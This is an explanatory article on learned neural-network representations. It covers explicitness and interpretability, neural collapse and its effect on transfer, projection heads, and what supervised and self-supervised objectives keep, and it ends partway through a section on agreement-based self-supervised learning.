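# Task-Specific and General-Purpose Learned Representations: Explicitness, Transfer and Interpretability

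## What do "explicit", "implicit", "task-specific" and "task-agnostic" mean?

In machine learning, a representation is the vector, or set of vectors, that a neural network computes from an input and passes on to later steps. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a widely read review, described the aim as learning representations that make it easier to extract useful information when building predictors. This description doesn't specify which task the information should be useful for, or what kind of reader should find it easy to extract. A network can represent exactly what one known task needs, in a form that takes almost no work to read, or it can represent its input in a general way that serves many tasks without being specific to any of them. The difference affects how well a network's training carries over to new problems and how far a person can follow what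 the network computes.

### Encoders, readouts and two ways of training

A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph of a mug on a kitchen table consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and no single one of them shows whether a mug is present. An encoder is the part of a network that turns this input into a representation. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, the encoder's output is a vector of 512 numbers. A readout, also called a head, is a small model that turns a representation into an answer for one task. A linear readout, the simplest kind, multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Applied to the same vector, one set of weights might detect whether there is a mug and another whether its handle is on the left.

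A linear probe is a linear readout trained on top of a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the encoder itself for the new task. Transfer is performance on a task or dataset other than the one the encoder was trained on, and the label budget is the number of labelled examples available for the new task.

An encoder is task-specific if it was trained for one target known in advance. In supervised training, people or measuring instruments supply the target for every example, such as the label "mug" for a photograph of a mug. The network predicts the label, a loss function measures the error, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights of the encoder and readout together to reduce it. The loss depends only on this error, so encoding a property of the photograph that does not help predict the label does not lower the loss.

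Self-supervised learning creates a prediction problem from unlabelled data. One common method hides patches of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in from the rest. Another trains the encoder to give two crops of the same photograph similar vectors, while keeping the vectors of other photographs apart. Neither method uses labels such as "mug", though filling in a mug's hidden handle does require some information about shape, lighting and material. An encoder is task-agnostic if its training made no reference to the tasks it would later serve.

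### Explicit and implicit

A property is explicit in a representation if a simple readout can recover it, and implicit if it is present but takes a complex readout or many labels to recover. Neither term means much unless the property and the readout are specified.

In his book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit. For example, the string 37 makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary string 100101 does the same for powers of two. It is easy to see whether a decimal numeral is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, and the reverse is true of binary numerals. Marr concluded that making some information explicit always pushes other information into the background. In 1990, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed measuring explicitness by how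 much computation a given creature must do to extract the information. By this measure, "the fifth root of 3125" is a less explicit way of writing 5 than "5" is, unless the reader has memorised the powers of five. Current usage in machine learning keeps Kirsh's two main points, that explicitness comes in degrees and that it depends on the reader, but replaces the creature with a readout.

The standard example of implicit information is the identity of a face in the retina. About a million nerve cells carry the image out of the eye, so one view of a face is a point in a space with about a million dimensions. As the face turns, the point moves over a curved surface. A second face produces a second surface, and DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, compare the two to sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets do not cross, so the signals contain enough information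 to tell the faces apart. That information is implicit because a linear readout can only divide the space with one flat cut, and no flat cut separates the crumpled sheets.

The object's category is explicit several processing stages later, in the inferior temporal cortex. DiCarlo and Cox report that linear classifiers could read it from about 200 neurons there, despite changes in the object's position and size. The same classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population modelled on V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and stronger nonlinear classifiers did little better on the temporal cortex signals. The success therefore came mostly from the format of the signals rather than the power of the classifier, although the V1 half of the comparison was simulated. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, explain that the visual system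 cannot create information about the object as signals pass through it, and can only reformat what the retina delivered until a weighted sum is enough to identify the object.

"Explicit" and "implicit" also have two other meanings that can cause confusion. In work on 3D scenes, an "implicit neural representation" is a network that encodes a shape as a continuous function instead of a mesh or a point cloud, as in *Towards Generalising Neural Implicit Representations* (2021). This meaning is unrelated to how easily a readout recovers a property. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) calls a world model explicit when it is a separate component that simulates how an environment will change, and implicit when the predictive structure is part of the learned features.

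### Information, usefulness, format and use

"Implicit" describes only one of several ways a representation can fall short. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four aspects of representation. An internal state carries information if it depends statistically on something in the world. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. In the paper's example of a rat in a maze, the texture of the walls is useful if the rat is looking for a place to climb out, but not if it is running for food. The format is usable if downstream processes can work with it, and researchers usually use linear decodability as a proxy for this. The state is used if it has a causal effect on later processing.

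Each aspect can be present without the next. The retina carries useful information about object identity, but in an unusable format. A linear decoder might recover wall texture from a rat's internal representation, but that information is useless if the rat only needs to find cheese. A state can also hold relevant information in a perfectly decodable form while nothing downstream responds to it.

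"Explicit" belongs to the third aspect. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists tend to apply it to information that could be extracted in one more biologically plausible processing step. This makes explicitness relative to the decoder, just as an encrypted file represents its contents only for someone with the key. They also doubt that "linear" is quite the right standard for brains. It may be too strict because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, but also too lenient because real neurons connect to only a few of the cells that a linear readout can use. The same doubt applies to artificial networks, where the linear readout is a convention and later processing steps need not work the same way.

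For transfer, the first three aspects are enough, because an engineer who reuses a model needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original model used it. Explaining a model's behaviour depends on the fourth aspect, whether the model uses the information, because a property that a probe can decode may play no part in producing the output.

Whether a representation is useful depends on the task, and the same behavior can be described as a narrower or broader task. Running a maze is a special case of finding food, which is a special case of staying alive, and whether wall texture is relevant depends on which description one picks. On the most task-agnostic view in the literature, a good representation keeps as much of the input as possible while reformatting it for use across many tasks. Baker and colleagues point out that this view is hard to apply without a mathematical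 account of what a collection of tasks is, and that no comprehensive theory of that kind exists yet. In practice, "task-agnostic" means not specialized to any one of the tasks that researchers thought to test.

Training objectives can also fall between task-specific and task-agnostic. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024), a study of representations meant to prevent discrimination in later predictions, compared encoders trained on one stand-in task with encoders trained to reconstruct their input. Reconstruction made results more robust across a range of later tasks but worse on tasks that resembled the stand-in, and for some tasks it still did not produce useful representations. The study treats the choice between the two losses as a matter of degree and suggests that a mixture may often work best.

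### Readable by a linear model, readable by a person

People often say "explicit" when they mean something stronger, namely that one component of the vector stands for one concept that a person can state. That is a named variable. A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that an image has two properties, the angle of an object, *z*₁, and its brightness, *z*₂, and that an encoder outputs

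*c*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *c*₂ = *z*₁ − *z*₂.

A linear readout recovers the angle exactly, as (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2, and the brightness as (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/2, so both properties are fully explicit. But *c*₁ rises with both angle and brightness, so someone who inspects it alone can't determine either one.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *DCI-ES*. They used about a million real photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with seven recorded factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height, the background colour and two rotation angles of the arm. One representation they tested mixed the seven true values almost evenly into seven new numbers. They scored explicitness by how little readout capacity was needed to recover the factors, and disentanglement by how close each component came to capturing a single factor, with 1 as the best score on both. With neural-network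 readouts, starting from a linear one, the mixed representation scored 1.0 on explicitness and 0.13 on disentanglement. Changing the readout to random forests, which split the data on one component at a time, lowered the same representation's explicitness to 0.72.

In the brain, too, a population of neurons makes object identity explicit, although no single neuron in it stands for a named variable. Object identity can be read linearly from the inferior temporal cortex, but DiCarlo and colleagues stress that the typical neuron there does not detect any particular object. One neuron they describe as typical responded strongly to roughly a tenth of 213 object images, and those images had no obvious feature in common.

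Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, had already distinguished the two properties, using "explicitness" for how easily a factor can be recovered and "modularity" for the condition that each component carries at most one factor. Even a modular component is not quite a named variable, since someone still has to find out which factor it carries and whether that factor has a name.

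Eastwood and colleagues made up 14 further tasks from the robot-arm factors and compared 30 representations on them. Explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear readouts, and disentanglement correlated much more weakly. The comparison favours explicitness somewhat by construction, because every task was either a weighted sum of the factors or a threshold on one of them, and linear readouts do well on such tasks once the factors are linearly available. It still shows that a representation can become easier for machines to use without becoming easier for people to interpret.

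### Two contrasts, four combinations

"Task-specific" and "task-agnostic" describe how an encoder was produced, while "explicit" and "implicit" describe what a given readout can extract from its representations. The first distinction does not determine the second, and all four combinations occur.

| | Task-specific | Task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | An estimated object pose: three numbers for position and three for orientation, ready for a robot gripper | A dictionary of named factors, such as the seven recorded for the robot-arm photographs |
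| **Implicit** | The hidden layers of a classifier trained end to end | Self-supervised image features |

Both examples in the top row meet the stricter condition because each number has a name. The pose estimate is useful for only one question and can't be used to tell what colour the mug is. The list of seven factors can be used to answer any question about those factors, but someone had to write the list, and it leaves out other properties, such as a crack in the object. Methods that learn a sparse dictionary from an already trained network are meant to produce such a list without anyone writing it by hand.

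The bottom row needs more care, because a vector of several hundred numbers usually represents some properties explicitly and others implicitly. A linear probe may recover an object's category from self-supervised features, while recovering its exact pose may take a larger readout and many labels. In an end-to-end classifier, the early layers represent the category only implicitly, and the remaining layers make it explicit. The middle layers can also explicitly represent properties the network was not trained to predict. Baker and colleagues cite a network trained only to categorise objects, in which a linear decoder could recover the object's pose from the intermediate layers but not from the input or output layers. Eastwood and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on their robot-arm factors. A large enough readout recovered nearly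 everything, but the explicitness score was 0.82, no higher than for raw pixels, although the pixels gave the linear readout many more numbers to work with.

Still, two of the cells appear together so often that Eastwood and colleagues proposed studying the trade-off between "explicit but task-specific" and "implicit but task-agnostic" representations in its own right. The pairing arises mostly from the loss. When researchers know the target, they can include it in the training objective. A classifier's final readout is normally linear, so training succeeds only if a weighted sum of the entries in the encoder's last vector can recover the target, which makes the representation explicit about that target. If the target is a pose, each output number has a defined meaning from the start.

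Without a target, the objective doesn't specify which properties should get their own component. Many self-supervised losses compare vectors only by the angles or distances between them, so rotating the whole representation mixes the components without changing the loss. A linear readout works just as well after the rotation, but a person can no longer interpret the components one by one. Bengio and colleagues hoped that general assumptions about the world, such as that different tasks share underlying factors and that only a few factors matter for any one input, would push networks to separate those factors without a target. That has worked in part. On the robot-arm data, a standard variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, scored 0.15 on disentanglement, and a variant with extra pressure to separate factors scored 0.46. Their explicitness scores barely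 differed, at 0.71 and 0.74.

Marr's trade-off is a further reason, though it constrains long vectors less than numerals. DiCarlo and Cox contrast two ways of making identity explicit. A representation can collapse every view of a face to one point, which discards the pose. Or it can flatten the crumpled sheet formed by those views and align it with the sheets for other faces, so that one linear readout recovers identity and another recovers pose. The second way needs more dimensions. Among the plain autoencoders that Eastwood and colleagues trained, explicitness rose from 0.71 with 7 components to 0.93 with 500, partly because a linear readout has more weights to fit when the vector is longer. A wide general-purpose representation can thus make many properties explicit to a linear readout at once, even if none of its components means anything to a person.

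## What does training for a known target keep and discard?

A network trained to name the shape in a picture doesn't need the picture's colour. Its representation may keep the colour anyway, in which case someone can later reuse the network for a task that involves colour. In information theory, a representation that keeps everything the target requires is sufficient, and a sufficient representation that keeps nothing else is minimal.

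### Sufficient and minimal representations

Let *X* be the input, *Y* the target and *Z* the representation. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *Z* reduces the uncertainty about *X*, and it is zero if the two are independent. A representation is sufficient for the target if *I*(*Z*; *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Y*), which means that knowing *X* as well as *Z* would not improve predictions of *Y*. The raw input is sufficient, and so is any lossless copy of it. A minimal representation is a sufficient one with the smallest possible *I*(*X*; *Z*).

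The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, puts both conditions into a single objective. The best encoder is the one that minimises

*I*(*X*; *Z*) − *β* *I*(*Z*; *Y*).

The first term is the number of bits the representation keeps about the input, and the second is based on the number it keeps about the target. The objective penalizes the former and rewards the latter, with one bit about the target offsetting *β* bits about the input. The best encoder is close to a minimal sufficient one when *β* is large, but drops even some of the information that the target depends on when *β* is small.

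Suppose that images vary independently in shape, colour and position, with four equally likely values for each. There are 64 possible images, so identifying one takes 6 bits, 2 for each property. If the target is shape, an encoder that keeps everything scores 6 − 2*β* on the bottleneck objective, where lower is better. One that keeps only the shape scores 2 − 2*β*, and one that keeps nothing scores 0, so keeping only the shape is best whenever *β* is above 1. A readout that predicts colour from the shape alone will be right 25% of the time, which is chance, no matter how large it is or how many labels it is trained on.

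Adding colour to the list of tasks raises the minimum to 4 bits, and a readout still predicts position no better than chance. A coarser target lowers the minimum. If the target is only whether the shape is round, and two of the four shapes are, 1 bit is enough, but a readout can identify the exact shape from that bit only half the time.

The usual classification loss has no term like the first one in the bottleneck objective, so the 6-bit and 2-bit encoders can reach the same loss. Whether ordinary training ends up near one or the other is an empirical question.

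### Neural collapse

The best-known evidence that training discards what the target doesn't need comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho's *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained 480 image classifiers, using three types of network and seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. During this late phase, they tracked the vectors in the last layer before the readout.

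The vectors of all training images in a class converged until they nearly matched the class mean. Meanwhile, the class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The readout's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's mean, and eventually the readout did little more than pick the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues named this process neural collapse.

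Let *c* be the cosine of the final angle between any two of *K* class means. The means are scaled to length 1 and measured from their centre, so they sum to zero. The squared length of their sum is *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c*, which must also be zero, so *c* = −1/(*K* − 1). This gives the widest angle possible between every pair of *K* vectors, and the vectors span only *K* − 1 dimensions. Two class means point in opposite directions, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, about 109.5 degrees apart. With a thousand classes, the angle is barely more than 90 degrees.

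Training keeps changing the vectors after every answer is right because the loss still falls as the correct class's score rises further above the others. A network could get the same effect by making all its weights larger, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) cites a proof that, in certain cases of a simplified model where the last-layer vectors can take any value, every optimum of the usual loss with weight decay is fully collapsed.

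For the 64 images with shape as the target, full collapse would put 16 images on each corner of a tetrahedron. This would discard colour and position and keep only the 2 bits of the minimal representation. All classes would also be equally far apart, so the representation would no longer show which ones are similar. For example, a fully collapsed ImageNet classifier would place two breeds of terrier as far apart as a terrier and a teapot.

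Networks in ordinary use rarely reach full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the 2020 measurements, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on any of four image and text datasets within the standard number of training steps. Full collapse is therefore best treated as a limit that networks approach to different degrees.

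### Losses that raise accuracy and lower transfer

How closely a network approaches that limit depends partly on the loss. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They froze the networks and fitted linear readouts to the last layer's vectors for eight other image datasets. They measured collapse by class separation, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. A value of 0 means that images of one class are as scattered as images in general, and 1 means full collapse.

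The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, converts the readout's scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. It had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine, and its features transferred best on most datasets. Five of the nine losses show the pattern (accuracies in per cent):

| Training loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
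| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 92.4 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 91.6 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 68.1 | 90.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 62.0 | 89.9 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 39.8 | 82.2 |

Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer was −0.93. Losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting within one of them. Cosine softmax scores a class by the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the class's weight vector, divided by a number called the temperature. Cosines can't exceed 1, so at a high temperature the scores stay small, and the network can assign a class a high probability only by aligning the image very closely with it. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.562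 to 0.770. Accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, stayed at 77.6%, but accuracy on the cars dataset fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

Transfer accuracy falls so much on the cars dataset because the task is to identify the make and model. ImageNet sorts cars into a few broad categories, such as convertibles and sports cars, so the details that distinguish one model from another vary within a class. The pets dataset, by contrast, has 37 breeds of cat and dog, of which 25 are ImageNet classes, and label smoothing slightly improved transfer to it, from 92.0% to 92.9%. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet readout and trained a new one for the same thousand classes on 40,000 images, the networks with more class separation did better. They described the representations as "overfit" to the pretraining classes rather than to the pretraining images.

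Collapse on the training data isn't a reliable sign of success on the original task either. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which greater collapse was accompanied by worse performance on new images of the same classes and worse transfer.

### Earlier layers and discarded heads

A drop from 60.3% to 36.7% with a linear readout could mean that the vector has lost the details of the cars, or only that they have become implicit. Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer and found that the representations were similar whatever the loss, with consistent differences only in the last third. When they fine-tuned the whole network on the cars dataset, softmax and cosine softmax both reached 91.3%. Across all eight datasets, softmax averaged 86.2% and cosine softmax 85.1%, and most of that gap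 came from one dataset of scenes. Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, so it largely replaces the part that had specialised.

This agrees with the result Baker and colleagues cite, in which the middle layers of an object classifier made pose explicit but its output layer did not. It also suggests a remedy, to put extra layers between the encoder and the loss during training and remove them afterwards. Researchers call these layers a projection head, or projector.

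Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, tested the remedy on supervised ImageNet training. They used cosine softmax, which had badly hurt transfer in the earlier comparison, and measured transfer with linear readouts on 13 other datasets. Their transfer score is the average log-odds, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. For a single dataset, a score of 0.25 would mean 56% accuracy and 1.15 would mean 76%. Without a projector, their network reached 79.7% on ImageNet and 0.25 on transfer. With one hidden layer in the projector, it reached 79.8% and 1.15. Three hidden layers raised transfer further, to 1.33, but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 77.5%. They trained each version only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the jump from 0.25 to 1.15 is too large to dismiss as noise.

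Their explanation is that the loss pushes the output of the layer directly before it towards a vector with one large entry and the rest near zero. With a projector, this happens inside the projector, so the encoder's vectors stay less sparse. Less sparse vectors were associated with better transfer. But the spread of images within a class showed no strong relation to transfer on the new datasets, so within-class collapse can't fully explain the differences in transfer.

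Projection heads come from self-supervised learning, where the reason for discarding them is even clearer, because nobody needs the training problem solved for its own sake. *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) split an encoder's features into the part the head passes on to the loss and the part it drops. On every dataset tested except ImageNet, the dropped part was more useful than the head's output, though the full features were best. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) restricts how much information the head can pass on. In supervised training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised the accuracy of the encoder's features from 71.85% to 72.65% with one method and 72.85% with another. These gains are modest and concern the training task rather than transfer.

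Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, keep the head instead of discarding it. To reduce collapse in the encoder, they add a loss term that penalises image vectors lying very close to their nearest neighbours in the batch. To encourage collapse in the projector, which sits on top of the encoder, they fix its weights in the equal-angle arrangement. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets. For VGG17, an older convolutional network, the error on new classes was 41.85% with the encoder's features and 66.36% with the projector's.

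But the collapsed features were better for recognising images that belong to none of the training classes, because tight clusters make outliers easier to spot. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector using the projector's features also accepted 65% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 88% for the encoder's features. An engineer who wants both abilities therefore has reason to use a different layer for each.

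Compared with an ordinary VGG17, the method lowered transfer error from 49.54% to 41.85%, but performance on the training classes worsened by 0.44 percentage points. Transfer error fell much less for ResNet-18, from 49.42% to 47.72%, and hardly changed for a small vision transformer, from 52.68% to 52.63%. Part of the VGG17 result also depends on a change in how the encoder normalises its activations. With the more common batch normalisation, the error was 51.96%, so the evidence that the method alone controls collapse is weaker than the VGG17 comparison suggests.

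*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a separate stage between its features and a classifier. It trains this stage towards the equal-angle arrangement and stops training based on the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter. The method builds on a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that limiting collapse to some extent during pretraining improves transfer.

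### Transfer to related classes and related tasks

Galanti and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse helps transfer. They measure the collapse of two classes by *V*, the average of their variances divided by the squared distance between their means. If the training classes and the new classes are drawn at random from the same pool, and there are many training classes with many images each, then a small *V* on the training classes implies a small *V* on the new ones, which makes a new task easy to learn from a few labels. For *k* new classes with *n* labelled examples each, a classifier that picks the nearest class mean has an error of at most about 16(*k* − 1)*V*(1 + 1/*n*). This bound is loose, and with five classes it guarantees nothing unless *V* is below 1/64.

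Networks were trained on between 5 and 60 classes and tested on other classes from the same dataset. Training on more classes weakened collapse on those classes but led to stronger collapse and higher accuracy on the new ones. On Mini-ImageNet, a linear readout on frozen features distinguished five new classes with about 58% accuracy given one labelled example of each, and 72% given five. Guessing would give 20%.

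The disagreement with Kornblith and colleagues is mostly about what "new" means. A network trained on many shapes has to encode the properties in which shapes differ, and those properties will usually distinguish a new shape too, but they won't help with colour. New Mini-ImageNet classes are like the new shape, while car models are closer to colour because they differ in ways that the training labels ignored. For self-supervised features, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) attributes few-shot transfer to collapse along only the directions that a decision depends on.

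Transfer can also work between different kinds of target. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) assembled four million images of indoor scenes from about 600 buildings, each labelled for 26 tasks, including depth estimation, edge detection and scene classification. They trained a separate network for each task that could serve as a source. They then froze each network's encoder and trained small readouts from it for the other tasks, using 8 to 120 times less data than the original networks had needed. They limited the readout size and the data because, with a large readout and plenty of data, the raw image would have done as well as any representation.

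The results show which tasks help which others, including cases where two encoders together supply information that neither supplies alone. Using these results to choose which tasks to train in full and which to learn by transfer cut the labelled data needed for a set of ten tasks by roughly two-thirds, with almost no loss in performance. Task-specific encoders evidently keep a good deal of information that isn't needed for their own target, or that happens to be useful for other targets too.

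Encoders trained for one target can keep much more than that target requires. Zamir and colleagues found that transfer from surface normals to depth worked better than the reverse. Surface normals are the directions in which surfaces face. Taking derivatives of a depth map gives the normals, but normals alone don't give the distance to a wall. If each encoder kept only what its target required, the depth encoder would have everything needed for normals, and the normals encoder would lack part of what depth requires. The format in which an encoder presents information can therefore matter more than what its target logically contains.

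### Reuse for a family of tasks

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, treat content and format separately. They start from a family of future tasks and count two inputs as equivalent if every task in the family gives them the same answer. The groups of equivalent inputs form the coarsest state sufficient for the whole family. In the earlier example, a family with only the shape task divides the 64 images into 4 groups of 16, and adding the colour task divides them into 16 groups of 4. Adding tasks can split groups but never merge them. If an encoder gives the same vector to two inputs that some task distinguishes, no readout can get both right on that task.

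This is close to the older idea of a minimal sufficient representation, except that the list of tasks is explicit. Calling an encoder reusable is then meaningless unless we specify the tasks it can be reused for.

Meng and colleagues tested the theory by training pairs of encoders. One encoder in each pair learned only the source task, while the other also learned to predict an extra label, chosen because the future tasks depend on it. They then removed the readouts, froze the encoders and fitted new readouts with 1 to 16 labelled examples per value of the extra label. Across nine pairs trained on CIFAR-100, source performance differed by only 0.0036 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the encoders trained with the extra label scored 0.1718 higher on the new tasks.

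Source accuracy is thus a poor guide to reuse. However, one encoder was trained with labels that the other lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Not just any extra labels help, either. In a controlled version of the experiment, reuse was 0.6576 lower when the extra labels were shuffled among the images than when they were correct.

Another experiment varied the detail of the extra label. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into broader categories of five, and the label distinguished none, some or all of the five classes in a category. As the label became more detailed, the remaining uncertainty about the exact class fell from 2.32 bits to 1.35, 0.80, 0.40 and then zero. Average reuse rose at every step in both networks tested, though the gains were small, from 0.267 to 0.321 for a ResNet-18 and from 0.281 to 0.326 for a second type of network.

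Training with the extra label can also leave an encoder slightly worse prepared for other tasks. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, all the encoders solved the source task perfectly. Meng and colleagues then tested them on 1,004 new rules that were not built around the extra label. The encoders trained with the label scored 0.6040, compared with 0.6410 for those trained without it, and they scored lower in all five training runs.

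Meng and colleagues changed the format of a frozen representation without changing its content. They applied reversible changes of coordinates to its vectors, which had a reuse score of 0.4096. Applying the same change to all images left the score almost unchanged at 0.4099, because a new readout can learn the new coordinates as easily as the old. When the images were divided between two coordinate systems, and the readout had no information about which image used which, the score fell to 0.3449. It was 0.1836 with eight systems and 0.0154 with a system that varied from image to image. Undoing the changes restored the score to exactly 0.4096. All the information was there throughout, but no single readout could make full use of it when the coordinates differed between images. The experiment shows that format alone can ruin reuse, but because the changes were imposed after training, it does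 not show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

Keeping more information can make a task harder for a simple readout. Suppose the task is to tell whether two binary properties differ. An encoder that outputs only the answer discards the individual properties, but a linear readout of its output can always be right. If the encoder instead outputs both properties separately, the best linear readout gets one of the four combinations wrong, because no straight line separates the cases where the properties match from those where they differ.

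On tasks that the extra label was meant to serve, the extra training helped more when labels for those tasks were scarce. It improved reuse by 0.1715 with scarce labels and by 0.0241 with full labels, where the 95% confidence interval, from −0.026 to 0.099, includes zero. Training on the source task alone apparently kept most of the distinctions that the new tasks needed, because additional labels could not have made up for distinctions missing from the representation. Learning to use those distinctions just took more labeled examples.

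## What does training without labels keep, and for which tasks?

In the example of 64 images that vary in shape, colour and position, a network trained to name the shape can drop colour and position. A self-supervised network has no labels to predict, but it may also drop some properties, because it still has a loss to reduce and not every property helps to reduce it. Which properties help depends on the training problem that the designers made up.

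### Agreement, prediction and reconstruction

Many self-supervised image encoders learn by comparing views, which are randomly altered copies of a photograph. The usual alterations, called augmentations, are cropping, flipping, blurring, conversion to greyscale and colour jitter, which shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Training pushes the vectors of two views of the same photograph together. An encoder could meet this goal perfectly by outputting the same vector for every photograph, but its output would be useless. This failure, called representation collapse, is more drastic than neural collapse, which merges only images of the same class. Every method that trains views to agree needs some way to prevent representation collapse.

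SimCLR, a method from 2020, prevents it by contrast with other photographs. Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, write its loss for a view *v* with partner *v*⁺ as

−log [ exp(*s*(*v*, *v*⁺)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*(*v*, *v*′)/*τ*) ],

where *s* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, *τ* is a temperature, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch, including the partner. A batch of 256 photographs contains 512 views, so each view has 511 others. If every vector is the same, the loss is the logarithm of 511, about 6.2. If partners coincide and all other vectors are at right angles to them, the loss is only about 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1.

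Other methods do not compare each photograph with others. VICReg and Barlow Twins penalise vectors whose components barely vary or duplicate one another. W-MSE whitens the vectors, forcing every component to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the rest. BYOL and DINO train a student network to match the output of a teacher, a copy of the network whose weights slowly follow the student's. All these methods favour properties that two views of a photograph share and that differ between photographs.

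A related family of methods predicts the vector of one part of an image, rather than its pixels, from another part. In SimDINOv2, the method that Moummad and colleagues use for plants, the teacher receives all the patches of an image and the student receives a version with some patches blanked out. The student then predicts the teacher's vectors for the missing patches. This favours local information that can be predicted from the surroundings, such as which part of a leaf a missing patch shows. The student can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact pattern of specks on the leaf, without increasing its error, as long as the teacher's vectors leave it out too. Collapse is still a risk, because the student can easily match a teacher that outputs the same vector for every input.

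Masked reconstruction predicts the pixels themselves, which rules out collapse as a solution, because a decoder cannot rebuild different photographs from the same vector. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) points out that the vectors must then be as informative about the input as possible. The loss therefore favours keeping colour, texture and lighting, whether or not a later task needs them. It does not favour vectors from which a linear readout can find the object's category, because a decoder with many layers rebuilds the image.

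Published accuracies fit this account loosely. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) lists linear-readout results for vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, trained on ImageNet without labels. MAE, the best-known masked reconstruction method, reached 75.1% on ImageNet after 1,600 passes through the data. DINO reached 78.2% with a smaller network and 400 passes. I-JEPA, which predicts the vectors of hidden regions, reached 79.3% with the largest network of the three. On a dataset of aircraft models, however, DINO reached 63.6% and MAE 61.9%, both well above I-JEPA's 55.4%. Because the networks also differ in size and training length, these results don't isolate the effect of the training objective.

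Morcos, Bordes and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding contrastive versus reconstructive self-supervised learning of Vision Transformers*, compared the two kinds of network layer by layer. Their representations diverged in the early layers, and the differences carried over to how well a linear readout could separate the classes. Fine-tuning made a reconstructive network more similar to a contrastive one that had not been fine-tuned. We would expect this if reconstruction leaves category information present but implicit, although similarity between representations is only indirect evidence.

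### Properties that stay the same across views

*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly what an ideal encoder keeps when trained with an agreement objective. The paper assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and an encoder with *r* whitened outputs. Training maximises the average inner product between the encoder's vectors for two views of the same photograph.

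The main tool is the two-view operator, *T*, which takes any function *f* that assigns a number to an image and returns another such function, *Tf*. For each view, *Tf* is the average of *f* over the other views of the same photograph. If the augmentations never change *f*, *Tf* equals *f*. If they scramble *f* completely and its mean is zero, *Tf* is zero everywhere. Between these extremes are functions that *T* multiplies by a number *λ* between 0 and 1. This number, the eigenvalue, measures how stable the function is across views.

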